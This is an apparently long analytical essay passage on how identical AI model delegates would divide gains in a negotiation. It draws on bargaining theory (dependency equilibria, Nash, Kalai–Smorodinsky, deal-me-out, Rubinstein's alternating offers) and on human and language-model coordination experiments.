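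In the unequal case, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. They choose at the same time, and each again expects to have an influence of 50 percentage points on the other's choice. Under Finnveden's plan, Alice pays the $1 and Bob transfers $2.33. Alice expects to gain half of $2.33, minus the $1 she pays, and Bob expects to gain half of $5, minus the $2.33 he transfers. Each expected gain is about $0.17.

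Finnveden notes that many other plans would leave both better off, and thinks that the one with equal expected gains is plausibly the most natural. Alice gains from any transfer above $2, and Bob gains from any transfer below $2.50. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, applied to these expected gains, both select a transfer of $2.25, which gives Alice an expected gain of about $0.13 and Bob $0.25. They differ from the equal-gains plan because each dollar Bob transfers costs him a full dollar but raises Alice's expected gain by only 50 cents.

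A transfer of $3 would fail because Bob would expect to lose $0.50 by taking part, even though he and Alice would each finish $2 ahead if both kept to the plan. It would work if each were certain that the other would make the matching choice. The strength of the correlation therefore limits which divisions are possible but doesn't determine which of them results.

Finnveden also derives a condition for any deal to exist. Suppose each dollar that Alice spends gives Bob *m* dollars and each dollar that Bob spends gives Alice *n* dollars. Alice thinks that taking part raises the chance of Bob doing so by *c*, and Bob thinks the same about Alice with a figure of *k*. If Alice spends $1 and Bob spends *t*, Alice gains when *c* × *n* × *t* is more than 1, and Bob gains when *k* × *m* is more than *t*. Some value of *t* satisfies both requirements exactly when

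*c* × *k* × *m* × *n* > 1.

In the example, this product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, so some transfer would suit both. If each expected an influence of only 40 percentage points, the product would be 0.8 and no transfer would suit both.

The delegates in the pump deal have an advantage over Alice and Bob because they can exchange messages and sign a contract. They need correlation only to predict which terms the other side will insist on, not to make it deliver. Finnveden's condition concerns whether any acceptable terms exist.

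### Disagreeing about what matches

Agents may also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, gives an example in which another agent can pay $1 so that you get $10, keep its $1 and give you $1 at no cost to itself, or keep its $1 and leave you with nothing. You might regard the free gift as the default while the other agent regards leaving you with nothing as the default, so the two of you would measure its generosity from different starting points. Two delegates have the same problem if one measures gains from (40, 0) and the other from the stalemate at (0, 0).

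*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that agents with very different options may still be in similar positions when they make a more abstract choice, which is whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. If so, one agent's commitment is evidence that others will commit too. This reasonably answers the worry that unequal agents cannot cooperate at all. It helps less with shares, because two firms dividing 100 have the same combined payoff however they split it.

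An abstract rule also makes self-deception easier. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, agrees that unequal agents can follow a common rule that leads them to different actions. It warns against "superrationalizing", in which an agent is guided by a different rule from the one it thinks it follows. For example, people with popular values might decide that everyone should support whatever most people favour, without noticing that they like this rule because it suits them. People with unusual values would not reach the same conclusion, so the expected cooperation would never appear.

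Something similar could easily happen in the pump deal. A's delegate considers several principles, concludes that fairness means respecting outside options, and demands 70. B's delegate considers the same principles but concludes that fairness means equal amounts, so it demands 50. Both have followed the rule "find a respectable principle that favours the client", though each thinks its rule was neutral. Their reasoning was exactly the same, and it led them to incompatible demands.

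### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's paper gives a formal account of which outcomes correlated reasoners can sustain. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes that the other player's behaviour stays the same. Spohn allows the two choices to be linked, so a player who considers a different action also revises its expectation of what the other will do.

The definition starts from a joint probability distribution over pairs of actions, which represents the players' shared beliefs. For each action, we calculate the expected payoff to the player who takes it, using the probabilities of the other player's actions *given* that action. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action that either player might take has at least as high an expected payoff as any of that player's alternatives. Conditional probabilities are undefined for an action with zero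 probability, so Spohn gives every action a small positive probability and lets the probabilities of the unwanted actions shrink towards zero.

Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, because each player can regard its own defection as a sign that the other will defect. No other dependency equilibrium of that game is better for either player, so mutual cooperation is the obvious one to choose.

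Spohn's example of Bach or Stravinsky is closer to bargaining. Ann and Bob want to attend a concert together. If both go to Bach, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. Meeting at either concert is a dependency equilibrium. But if each believes the other will match their choice, Ann picks Bach and Bob picks Stravinsky, so both get nothing.

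If Ann and Bob always met, with an even chance of Bach or Stravinsky, each would get 1.5 on average, but this is not a dependency equilibrium. Ann would then take her choice of Bach as a sure sign that Bob was going there too. Meeting there is worth 2 to her, while meeting at Stravinsky is worth only 1, so she would never choose Stravinsky. The game also has dependency equilibria in which the two often miss each other, and in the worst of these they never meet.

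In a later paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus argue that beliefs of this kind need not be magical thinking, because two choices can be correlated through a common cause without either causing the other. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the two criminals' long shared career may still shape their beliefs about each other after the police separate them. Copies of a model have a more obvious common cause, because one training process produced the weights they both use.

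### The folk theorem

Spohn also proves that any pair of actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games.

The pump deal shows how the proof works. If both delegates demand 100, A gets 40 and B gets nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither delegate can do better by changing its own demand while the other demands 100. Both firms prefer the demands 70 and 30. Suppose the delegates believe these demands are almost certain, with a tiny chance of a stubborn case in which one side departs from them and the other demands 100. If A's delegate demands 70, it expects B's to demand 30, and A gets 70. If it demands anything else, it must be in the stubborn case, where A gets at most 40. So 70 is its best demand, and the same argument makes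 30 the best demand for B's delegate. The conclusion still holds as the chance of the stubborn case shrinks to zero.

This argument doesn't depend on the numbers 70 and 30. It works equally well for 50 and 50, for 99 and 1, or for demands of 50 and 20, which leave 30 units unclaimed.

Treutlein extends the theorem to players who are unsure of one another's values and choose from a continuous range of actions. It follows that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium when its disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses only one property of the Nash solution, that it leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and an equal split of the gains also have this property, as does an equal split of the whole if A's other offer is worth at most 50.

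All of these results assume that the players have the same beliefs about how their actions are linked. Treutlein considers this assumption too strong unless something makes the beliefs match, such as repeated interaction or the ability to simulate each other. Shared weights could also make copies' beliefs match, at least roughly.

Correlated reasoning gives copies a good reason to avoid wasteful outcomes, provided that they recognise what their twin will accept, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer one efficient division to another. Both clients do better with demands of 65 and 35 than with demands of 50 and 20, so each copy has a reason to reject the lower pair and to expect its twin to reject it. The copies have no such shared reason to choose between a 70–30 split and a 50–50 split, because each client prefers a different one.

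### Shared habits without reasoning about a twin

Copies may agree simply because training gave them a habit of proposing equal splits. Both would then propose 50-50 without considering that they are alike. Their proposals would be correlated, but not through superrational reasoning. In a passage that appears in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed distinguishes statistical correlations from the decision-maker's conditional beliefs. Only those beliefs matter to evidential decision theory, the view that people should choose the action that would be the best news about what will happen.

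A delegate that treats its choice as evidence of the other side's should behave differently if it learns that the other side is a person or another company's model, because its choice is then much weaker evidence. A delegate acting from habit might not change its behavior. Habit can also make two copies match even if they don't know they are copies, while evidential reasoning requires each to believe that the other is similar.

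Copies that share a habit can still make incompatible demands. If a model always demands 60, two copies in the symmetric demand game both get nothing, whereas evidential reasoning would lead each to demand 50. A habit can also depend on the delegate's role. If a model concedes more easily when selling than when buying, two copies would reliably reach deals, and the buyer's client would usually get more, although no bargaining principle recommends that split.

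A delegate might notice its own inclination before it decides, which complicates the evidential argument. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who already knows they want to smoke learns nothing more about their lungs by smoking. Similarly, a delegate that feels inclined to propose a 50–50 split has already learned what its twin is probably inclined to propose. Following or overriding that inclination gives it further evidence about the twin only if the twin would handle its own inclination similarly. This seems likely for copies, since the same weights produce both the inclination and any reconsideration of it.

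### Can a delegate be wrong about its twin?

The evidential argument depends on what a delegate believes would happen if it chose differently, which it can't test because it makes only one choice. Suppose A's delegate considers proposing a 70–30 split, predicts that B's delegate would harden its position, and proposes 60–40 instead. B's delegate might have accepted 70–30, but A's delegate never finds out.

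According to this objection, beliefs about correlations are partly subjective. Experience corrects a reasoner's beliefs about arithmetic or prices, but it provides little evidence about choices the reasoner never makes. Two agents could be equally accurate about everything they can check and still disagree about how their choices are linked. They could keep missing good deals without either ever learning that it was mistaken.

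This objection is serious for agents with different origins, such as AI systems from different companies. It is less serious for copies, because it requires the two sides to judge unobserved choices by different methods, and copies use the same ones. A developer can also test some beliefs about those choices by running both sides of a negotiation thousands of times, making one delegate propose a 70–30 split, and recording what the other does.

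The reply has two gaps. First, even with identical methods, a delegate's instructions may bias its guesses about what its twin will accept. A's delegate may find it easy to imagine its twin accepting a 70/30 split, while B's delegate finds it just as easy to imagine its twin accepting 50/50. Second, when the delegates' beliefs do agree, they tend to be self-confirming. If both copies believe that only 70/30 will avoid a breakdown, they will agree on 70/30. If training had left both believing the same about 50/50, they would agree on that instead. In either case, they would see no evidence that another split was possible.

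## Which division would stand out to identical reasoners?

If each copy holds out for the split it expects its twin to insist on, the outcome depends on where that expectation comes from. The two copies learned from the same text, so a division that seems obvious to one will probably seem obvious to the other. Bargaining theorists would propose the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while most other people would propose an equal split.

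### The case for the Nash solution

Treutlein favours the Nash solution as a focal point for reasoners in separate parts of a very large universe. They never communicate, so each has to guess which compromise the others will choose. A reasoner who adopts an elaborate formula has little reason to think anyone else has adopted it. Treutlein therefore looks for a simple solution that follows from a few plausible axioms, because other reasoners may start from the same axioms. He also treats the economics literature as evidence, since other reasoners are more likely to find a solution that economists have already found.

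Treutlein admits that this argument is informal. It assumes that if one reasoner searches for plausible axioms and finds them, the others will run the same search and find the same ones. He presents this assumption as a judgement about psychology and does not support it with an equilibrium analysis.

The assumption is easier to accept for copies of a model. A copy only needs to find the principle that its twin will think of, not one that every reasoner in the universe would discover. Treutlein reports that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution as for Kalai–Smorodinsky. He concedes that Nash is the more famous name and published first, so another history might have produced other counts. This matters for reasoners on other planets, but less for two copies, which share our history. On the other hand, a model has presumably read far more about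 people splitting bills, profits and inheritances in half than about either solution.

Treutlein also draws support from games in which the players make offers. In the best-known version, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1982, the two sides take turns proposing a division, which the other accepts or refuses. Delay hurts both sides, either because they are impatient or because each refusal might end the talks.

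In the pump deal, suppose each refusal brings a 10% chance of collapse, which would leave A with 40 and B with nothing. Let *x* be A's share when A's delegate proposes, and *z* be A's share when B's delegate proposes. Each proposer offers the other side just enough to make accepting as good as refusing:

*z* = 0.1 × 40 + 0.9*x*

100 − *x* = 0.9 × (100 − *z*)

The solution is about 71.6 for *x* and 68.4 for *z*, so proposing first gives a small advantage. With a 1% chance of collapse, *x* and *z* are 70.15 and 69.85. As the chance shrinks towards zero, both approach 70, which is A's share under the Nash solution. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved the general result in 1986.

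This argument is stronger for delegates, who can make real offers, than for Treutlein's reasoners. Treutlein can only hope that bargaining without contact would work out similarly. But the game assumes that a collapse leaves A with 40, so it supports the Nash solution once the delegates agree on the disagreement point and doesn't help them choose that point.

### Treutlein's objections to Kalai–Smorodinsky

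Treutlein thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less likely to stand out. Some games in which players make offers lead to it, but he thinks there are fewer of them and that the solution has weaker support. Its axioms also become awkward with more than two players. One set he cites needs an independence axiom that applies only when all players' ideal payoffs have shrunk in the same proportion, plus a guarantee that each of *n* players gets at least 1/*n* of their ideal gain.

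The Nash solution extends more naturally to larger groups. Terje Lensberg showed in 1988 that a condition called multilateral stability can replace independence. This condition requires that if some parties to an agreed division leave with their payoffs, the remaining parties arrive at the same shares when they bargain again over what is left. Treutlein finds this axiom very appealing.

Treutlein also rejects the fairness argument for Kalai–Smorodinsky, which is that a side should end up better off if its best possible outcome improves. He thinks that fairness between two players means splitting the gains equally or according to their power, and that an equal split makes sense only if both sides value some common currency equally.

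The defenders can reasonably reply that many negotiators start from the best they could hope for and make concessions from there, and that two delegates that both did so might well concede in proportion. A client would also have good reason to complain if its prospects improved and its delegate then came back with less, as can happen under the Nash solution. But these arguments concern what delegates ought to do or might do, while Treutlein's claim is about which rule they would expect each other to use. His evidence on this is thin but favours Nash.

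Treutlein's most concrete objection involves three players, two of whom want exactly the same thing. Without a compromise, the first two get a utility of 2 each and the third gets 1. Cooperating would give them one more unit of utility to divide between the two goals. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each player gets the same fraction of the most they could gain, so each goal gets half a unit and the utilities are (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). He thinks this is wrong because two players share the first goal. If they had wanted different things, each of the three would have received a third of a unit.

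The Nash solution takes the number of people into account. If the shared goal gets *g*, the product of the three gains is *g* × *g* × (1 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is 2/3. The utilities are then about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). (Treutlein prints 2.3 for the third player, apparently a slip, since there is only one unit to divide.)

This example doesn't count against Kalai–Smorodinsky in a deal between two principals, each with its own interests. It may even support Kalai–Smorodinsky when the bargainers are AI models, because extra copies are easy to run. If firm A sent two delegates to the pump negotiation and the Nash solution treated each as a player, the product would be *g* × *g* × (60 − *g*). This is largest when *g* is 40, so A would get 80 instead of 70 by running another copy. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A would still get 70. The obvious remedy is to count principals instead of delegates,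 which brings us back to two players.

### The case for an equal split

An equal split is simpler than either solution. The delegates need only a unit that both sides use, such as dollars or hours, and don't have to know how cautious their clients are or what the best possible deal would be. If simplicity makes a rule easier for a twin to find, as Treutlein argues, halving the gains has an advantage over maximising a product. In most haggling over money, the Nash solution amounts to an equal split anyway.

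The difficulty is that there may be several things to halve. Suppose the 100 in the pump deal is the profit on sales of 300, with costs of 200, of which A pays 70 and B pays 130. The delegates could divide the money equally in at least three ways:

| What they halve | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80 | 20 |
| Profit | 50 | 50 |
| Gains over no deal | 70 | 30 |

A's delegate would be willing to propose a 50–50 split of sales, and B's delegate a 50–50 split of profit. Both could call their proposal equal, and the term "fifty–fifty" adds to the confusion because it doesn't specify what is being divided.

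A shared way of presenting the deal could settle which division stands out. If both clients' instructions describe a profit of 100, both delegates see half of 100 first. If both instead list the gain of 60 over no deal, half of 60 may stand out. When clients write their instructions separately and each uses the figures that suit it, the delegates lose some of the advantage of thinking alike.

### What people settle on

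Experiments with people have tested these candidates since the 1970s. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, had thirty pairs bargain face to face. Some pairs divided a dollar, others divided a dollar of which one player could take at most 60 cents, and the rest divided 60 chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with the player who faced no cap, or whose chips were worth more, listed first.

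| What the pair divided | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal money | What pairs agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A dollar, one player capped at 60 cents | 50, 50 | 62.5, 37.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 chips of unequal value | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

The cap made no difference, which Nash's independence axiom requires but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not. But the pairs with chips violated scale invariance, which both solutions satisfy. They gave the player with the less valuable chips 40 of the 60, so that both earned the same amount of money. Equal money is the only candidate that fits all three rows. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their payoffs with each other's whenever they can.

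Bargainers can compare payoffs only if they know them. Roth and Malouf (1982) review their 1979 experiment, in which pairs bargained over 100 lottery tickets. A player with 60 tickets had a 60% chance of winning a prize, and the prizes could differ, for example $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. Each player prefers more tickets to fewer, whatever the prizes are, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 50 tickets.

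When players knew only their own prize, they agreed on splits close to 50–50. When both knew both prizes, agreements moved well towards equal expected winnings, which would have required 75 tickets for the player with the $1.25 prize and 25 for the other. Whether players equalised tickets or expected winnings therefore depended on what both of them could see. Two delegates that know what the deal is worth to each side are like the players who knew both prizes. Delegates that know only their own client's figures would have less information for comparing gains, and might fall back on percentages.

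A more recent experiment most directly compares Nash's solution with equal gains. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021) had buyers and sellers agree on both a quantity of a good and the number of tokens the buyer would pay for it. Buyers had enough tokens to pay for the quantity that maximised the total gains in one version of the experiment, but not in the other two.

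An invented example with simpler numbers shows why the solutions differ when money is short. Each unit of a good is worth $3 to a buyer and costs the seller $1 to make, but the buyer has only $10. If they trade *q* units for the whole $10, the buyer gains 3*q* − 10 and the seller gains 10 − *q*. At 5 units, each gains $5. Each further unit adds $3 to the buyer's gain and takes only $1 from the seller's, so the product of the gains rises until *q* is about 6.7, where the buyer gains $10 and the seller $3.33. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the same answer here.

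Duffy and colleagues estimated from bargains in which buyers had enough tokens that the two sides had equal bargaining power. They used that estimate to predict the outcomes when buyers were short of tokens, and found strong evidence for the proportional solution, which here means equal gains, over the Nash solution. Steinerberger cites their experiment as some evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Duffy and colleagues didn't test that solution because it responds to a shortage of tokens much as the Nash solution does. Their result therefore probably counts against both.

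Recent experiments have more often ended close to equal splits, but some evidence points the other way. In their review of earlier experiments, Duffy and colleagues cite Douglas Heckathorn's 1978 finding that people were more likely to end up at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than at the Nash solution. They also describe experiments in which a substantial proportion of players chose an unequal division with a larger total over an equal one. Equality seems to be less attractive when it reduces the total, which it doesn't do in a deal where a dollar less for one side is a dollar more for the other.

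People can also learn to use other divisions. In *Focal points and bargaining* (1993), experimenters conditioned groups of subjects to use one of four bargaining solutions in a simple demand game, then let them play it for a long time. The median player ended up at an equilibrium, but not all groups ended up at the same one. We should expect roughly the same of models if training affects them the way conditioning affected these subjects.

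### Focal points when the two sides want different outcomes

In most experiments on focal points, the players want to make the same choice but don't care which choice it is. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested what happens when they do care, in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Two players who could not communicate each chose X or Y, and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When a match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two random players would match about 64% of the time.

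In another version, matching on X paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and matching on Y reversed the amounts. This cut the expected rate of matching to 38%, below the 50% expected if players chose at random. Most players chose the letter that paid the other player more. When the larger payment was $6, most chose the letter that paid themselves more, and players still matched less than half the time.

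Both patterns should worry anyone who relies on identical reasoning, because two players fail to coordinate whether both give way or both insist. In a negotiation over money, it is less harmful when both give way, because two modest demands still allow a deal, although they leave some of the money unclaimed.

In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems* (2013), Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui showed pairs of players valuable discs on a table, with a base for each player. The players separately claimed the discs they wanted, and if both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. Players tended to claim the discs nearer their own base, which helped them avoid conflicts even when this division gave one player more.

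The two results may be compatible. The letter X stands out equally to both players, so it gives neither a reason to accept less, whereas each player can tell from nearness which discs are theirs. If that is the explanation, a division such as 70–30 could be a workable focal point for two delegates as long as something in the situation links the 70 to A, as A's offer from the other manufacturer might. A 63–37 division without such a link would not be a workable focal point.

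### Copies of a language model that cannot talk

Experiments on language models have begun to test the same abilities. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closest to the superrational setting in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* They told each of thirteen models that the other player was running the same model, and asked it to maximise its own reward in a game played once without messages. They also rotated the labels of the actions so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination.

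The scores measure the two players' combined payoff. A score of 1 means the best possible outcome, 0 the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and −1 the worst possible outcome. Two commercial models did well in almost all of the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and battle of the sexes (the general name for games like Bach or Stravinsky).

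The eleven smaller open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) did much better when they had to choose the same action than when they had to choose different ones. In games that required different actions, several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Some also did badly in battle of the sexes, where Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that knowing the other player is a copy can be a disadvantage, because two copies with the same information have nothing to tell them apart and tend to make the same choice.

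Battle of the sexes is the game in this set that most resembles dividing a pie, because both players want a deal but prefer different ones. In an example from the paper, two copies both choose option A, which pays 3 to one and 2 to the other. Both do better than the 1.2 they would each have averaged by randomising according to the mixed equilibrium. But a score based on the combined payoff is the same whichever copy gets the 3, so it can't be used to tell whether a model systematically favours one role.

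Sinishaw and colleagues also didn't run a version in which the models believed they faced a stranger, so the successes could have come from either shared habit or reasoning about a twin.

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of copies of the same model with pairs of different models. They paired 23 open-weight models with one another and with themselves, 276 pairs in all, and had each pair play several games. One was a demand game over a dollar, like the one between the two firms but with five rounds.

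The researchers measured how similarly two models represent the same text internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that moving from 0 to 1 raises a player's earnings in the dollar game by 14% to 30%, depending on the text used for the measurement. Similarity still predicted success across the cooperative games after they allowed for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family or differed in size.

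Similar models therefore waste less of the dollar. But the players saw each other's demands and reasoning after each round, so this advantage may come partly from learning quickly to accommodate a familiar kind of partner. The two sides were also in identical positions, and an equal split was the only division that treated them alike. The result is good evidence that similarity helps models reach a deal, but little evidence of which unequal deal they would reach.

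Some models may demand too little. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In Nash demand games, the average demands of Anthropic's models across their opponents ranged from 32% to 41% of the pie, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. If two copies each demanded 32%, 36% of the pie would go unclaimed, and even at 41%, 18% would. These averages mostly come from ten-round games in which players saw the earlier choices, and some opponents were simple programs, so two copies playing each other might behave differently.

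The gains from playing a copy can also disappear when the partner is a different model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that turns AI safety risks into two-player games, compares models playing themselves with models playing each other. The cooperative models lost out in mixed pairings, and those that did better against themselves lost more. A principal whose delegate relies on playing a copy of itself therefore has reason to make sure that the other side is using the same model.

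### How models compare with people

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that earlier experimenters had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list, such as five times of the week, and the players scored only if they chose the same item. The researchers calculated how often two randomly chosen answers would match, relative to chance, so a score of 1 means no better than guessing.

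| Score when asked to coordinate | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each column of model scores pools two or three closely related large models, so the scores measure coordination between similar models, not exact copies. These models coordinated about as well as people or somewhat better. Models from different families coordinated less well, and people clearly outperformed the mixed group on the Nottingham questions.

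The models sometimes chose differently from people. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to match each other mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. This is a problem when a model has to coordinate with a person, but two copies can both choose 1979. On the Nottingham questions, the models also favoured options that were central in some sense. If that tendency carries over to dividing money, it would favour the midpoint, though the midpoint of the whole pie differs from the midpoint of the gains.

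Models also often chose the first item on the list, sometimes explaining that another model would probably do the same. This habit is more fragile because it depends on both players seeing the same list in the same order. Two delegates usually won't, because each reads instructions that a different client wrote. Asking the models to reason for longer didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave more elaborate explanations but still often chose the first item.

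Aharon and colleagues also tested bargaining without communication, using a version of the game with discs on a table. Each player assigns every disc to one side or the other. If the players agree, the chosen side gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. They paired a model's choices with those 93 university students had made in an earlier experiment, so the model's partner was a person, not a copy of itself.

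Two students playing each other earned about 51 points between them over the set of games. GPT-oss-120B and a student earned about 61, mainly because the model avoided disputes. It behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. One player took the blue side of the table and the other took the orange side, and orange earned more in both cases. When the model played blue, the student earned about 32 points to the model's 28.5. When the model played orange, it earned about 33.6 to the student's 27.7. When the model played blue and was told to maximise its own payoff, its average fell to 27.3. If both players followed a greedy program that claims every disc, they would disagree about all of them, and each would lose 20.8 points.

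## Does reasoning alike mean ignoring outside options and bargaining power?

Two copies that know the same facts also know which client is in the stronger position. In the pump deal, both delegates know that another manufacturer will pay A 40 and that B has nobody else to deal with. They can reason alike and still take this into account. How much it affects the division depends on the rule the copies share, and changing A's outside option shows how the possible rules differ.

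### Three rules and a better outside option

Suppose the other manufacturer raises its offer from 40 to 60. A and B can still earn 100 together, and B still earns nothing alone. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| Rule that both copies follow | A can earn 40 elsewhere | A can earn 60 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Split the gains equally | 70, 30 | 80, 20 |
| Split the whole equally | 50, 50 | No deal: 60, 0 |
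| Split the whole equally, unless one side can get more than half elsewhere; then match its outside option | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |

When A's outside offer improves, splitting the gains equally gives A half of the improvement. If the copies instead insist on splitting the total value equally, A takes the outside offer, and the firms lose 40 that they could have shared.

Economists call the third rule *deal-me-out*. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, describe its result as the agreement closest to an equal division that still leaves neither side worse off than no deal. An outside option of 40 has no effect under this rule, since A already gets 50. An outside option of 60 raises A's payoff to 60 and no further, so B receives the entire surplus of 40. (B might add a token amount to make sure that A signs.)

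### Why an outside option may not count

Under deal-me-out, A's option to walk away with 40 doesn't get it more than half, because B's delegate should question whether A would give up half to take 40. This can seem odd at first, since B would get nothing if A left.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) analyse this question in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* using Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. When each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse and leave A with 40, A gets 70. Now suppose instead that refusing only delays a deal. Each new offer takes a month to arrange, and both firms value money 1% less for each month they wait. The other manufacturer's offer stays open, but A earns nothing from it until A accepts it.

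If A had no outside option, the firms would split the 100 almost equally, with 50.25 for whoever proposed first. Suppose A's delegate now demands 70 and threatens to leave for A's outside option of 40. If B's delegate refuses, A can get 40 by leaving or about 50 by continuing to bargain. A's delegate would keep bargaining, so B's delegate can ignore the threat.

With an outside option of 60, A would rather leave than keep bargaining for 50. B's delegate therefore has to offer 60 but has no reason to offer 70, because A would accept 60. If A proposes first, it gets 60.4, because B would lose a little by waiting a month to make its own offer.

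Being copies can help the delegates judge which outside options matter. B's delegate can work out what it would do if it had A's instructions and A's 40. If it would keep bargaining, it has good evidence that A's delegate would too. A person bargaining with a stranger has to guess whether the stranger is stubborn, proud or badly informed.

The result depends on when a player can leave. In the model, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. In 1987 the economist Avner Shaked changed this so that a player could leave as soon as the other side refused its own offer, as a trader on the telephone might. A player can then call an offer final, and the game has some equilibria in which the other side believes this and others in which it doesn't. Delegates that exchange messages electronically may be closer to the telephone traders. If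 so, whether A's "70 or I leave" works would depend on what both copies expect, not just on A's outside option.

### What people do with outside options

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the strategic argument against the more usual approach of using the outside options as the disagreement point in the Nash solution. If A has an outside option of 40 in the pump deal, the strategic argument predicts that A gets about 50, and the usual approach predicts about 70. In the experiment, the strategic prediction that an outside option matters only if its holder would otherwise take it did comparatively well.

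Navarro and Veszteg's experiment was much less structured. They recruited 210 people, nearly all of them students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, which laid eggs that the players sold for real money. The players could chat and send or withdraw proposals. They could see both sides' circumstances, and an on-screen calculator showed what any division would pay each of them. Across twelve situations, the researchers varied how much each side's hens earned and what each side would have if the pair didn't agree.

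Equal money was the most common agreement. Deal-me-out was closest to the agreements on average, followed by an equal split of the gains. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fitted poorly. Deal-me-out differs from equal money only when one side's no-deal payoff is more than half of the total, which was true in five of the twelve situations. In those, many pairs did not agree on equal money, and most of the other agreements left both sides at least as well off as no deal.

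A significant minority still chose equal money, even though one player would have earned more by refusing. They did so when the equal split cost that player at most 44% of the no-deal payoff, but rarely when it cost 62% or more. If A could earn 60 elsewhere, accepting 50 would cost it only 17%, so some people in A's position would probably have accepted. A firm's delegate has less excuse to accept, because it would be giving up its client's money rather than small sums of its own, as the students did.

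Other experiments are less favourable to the strategic account. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first in one design. The theory's predictions largely failed, and the outcomes were often wasteful. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. The theory still had some value, because behaviour differed more where its predictions differed more.

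People may show such restraint because they feel uneasy about using an advantage the experimenter gave them. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, made players earn their no-deal payoffs. The players still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, so this unease can't be the whole explanation.

### How patience becomes bargaining power

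Even without an outside option, A can have bargaining power because waiting hurts it less than it hurts B. The copies are equally patient as negotiators, but their clients may not be. Suppose A values money 1% less for each month it waits, and B values it 3% less because it is paying off a high-interest loan.

Let δ₁ be what a unit of money next month is worth to A today, and δ₂ what it is worth to B. Here δ₁ is 0.99 and δ₂ is 0.97. As in the version with a risk of collapse, *x* is A's share when A's delegate makes the offer and *z* is A's share when B's delegate does, now as fractions of the 100. Each proposer again offers just enough to make accepting as good as refusing:

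*z* = δ₁*x*

1 − *x* = δ₂(1 − *z*)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1 − *x* = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂*x*, and therefore

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With these numbers, *x* is 0.03/0.0397, or about 0.756. A gets 75.6 if it proposes first and 74.8 if B does. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and A's share approaches B's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%.

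The same 0.75 can serve as A's weight in the weighted, or *asymmetric*, Nash solution. With a disagreement point of (40, 0), A then gets 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85 and B gets 15. Equal weights would give A 70.

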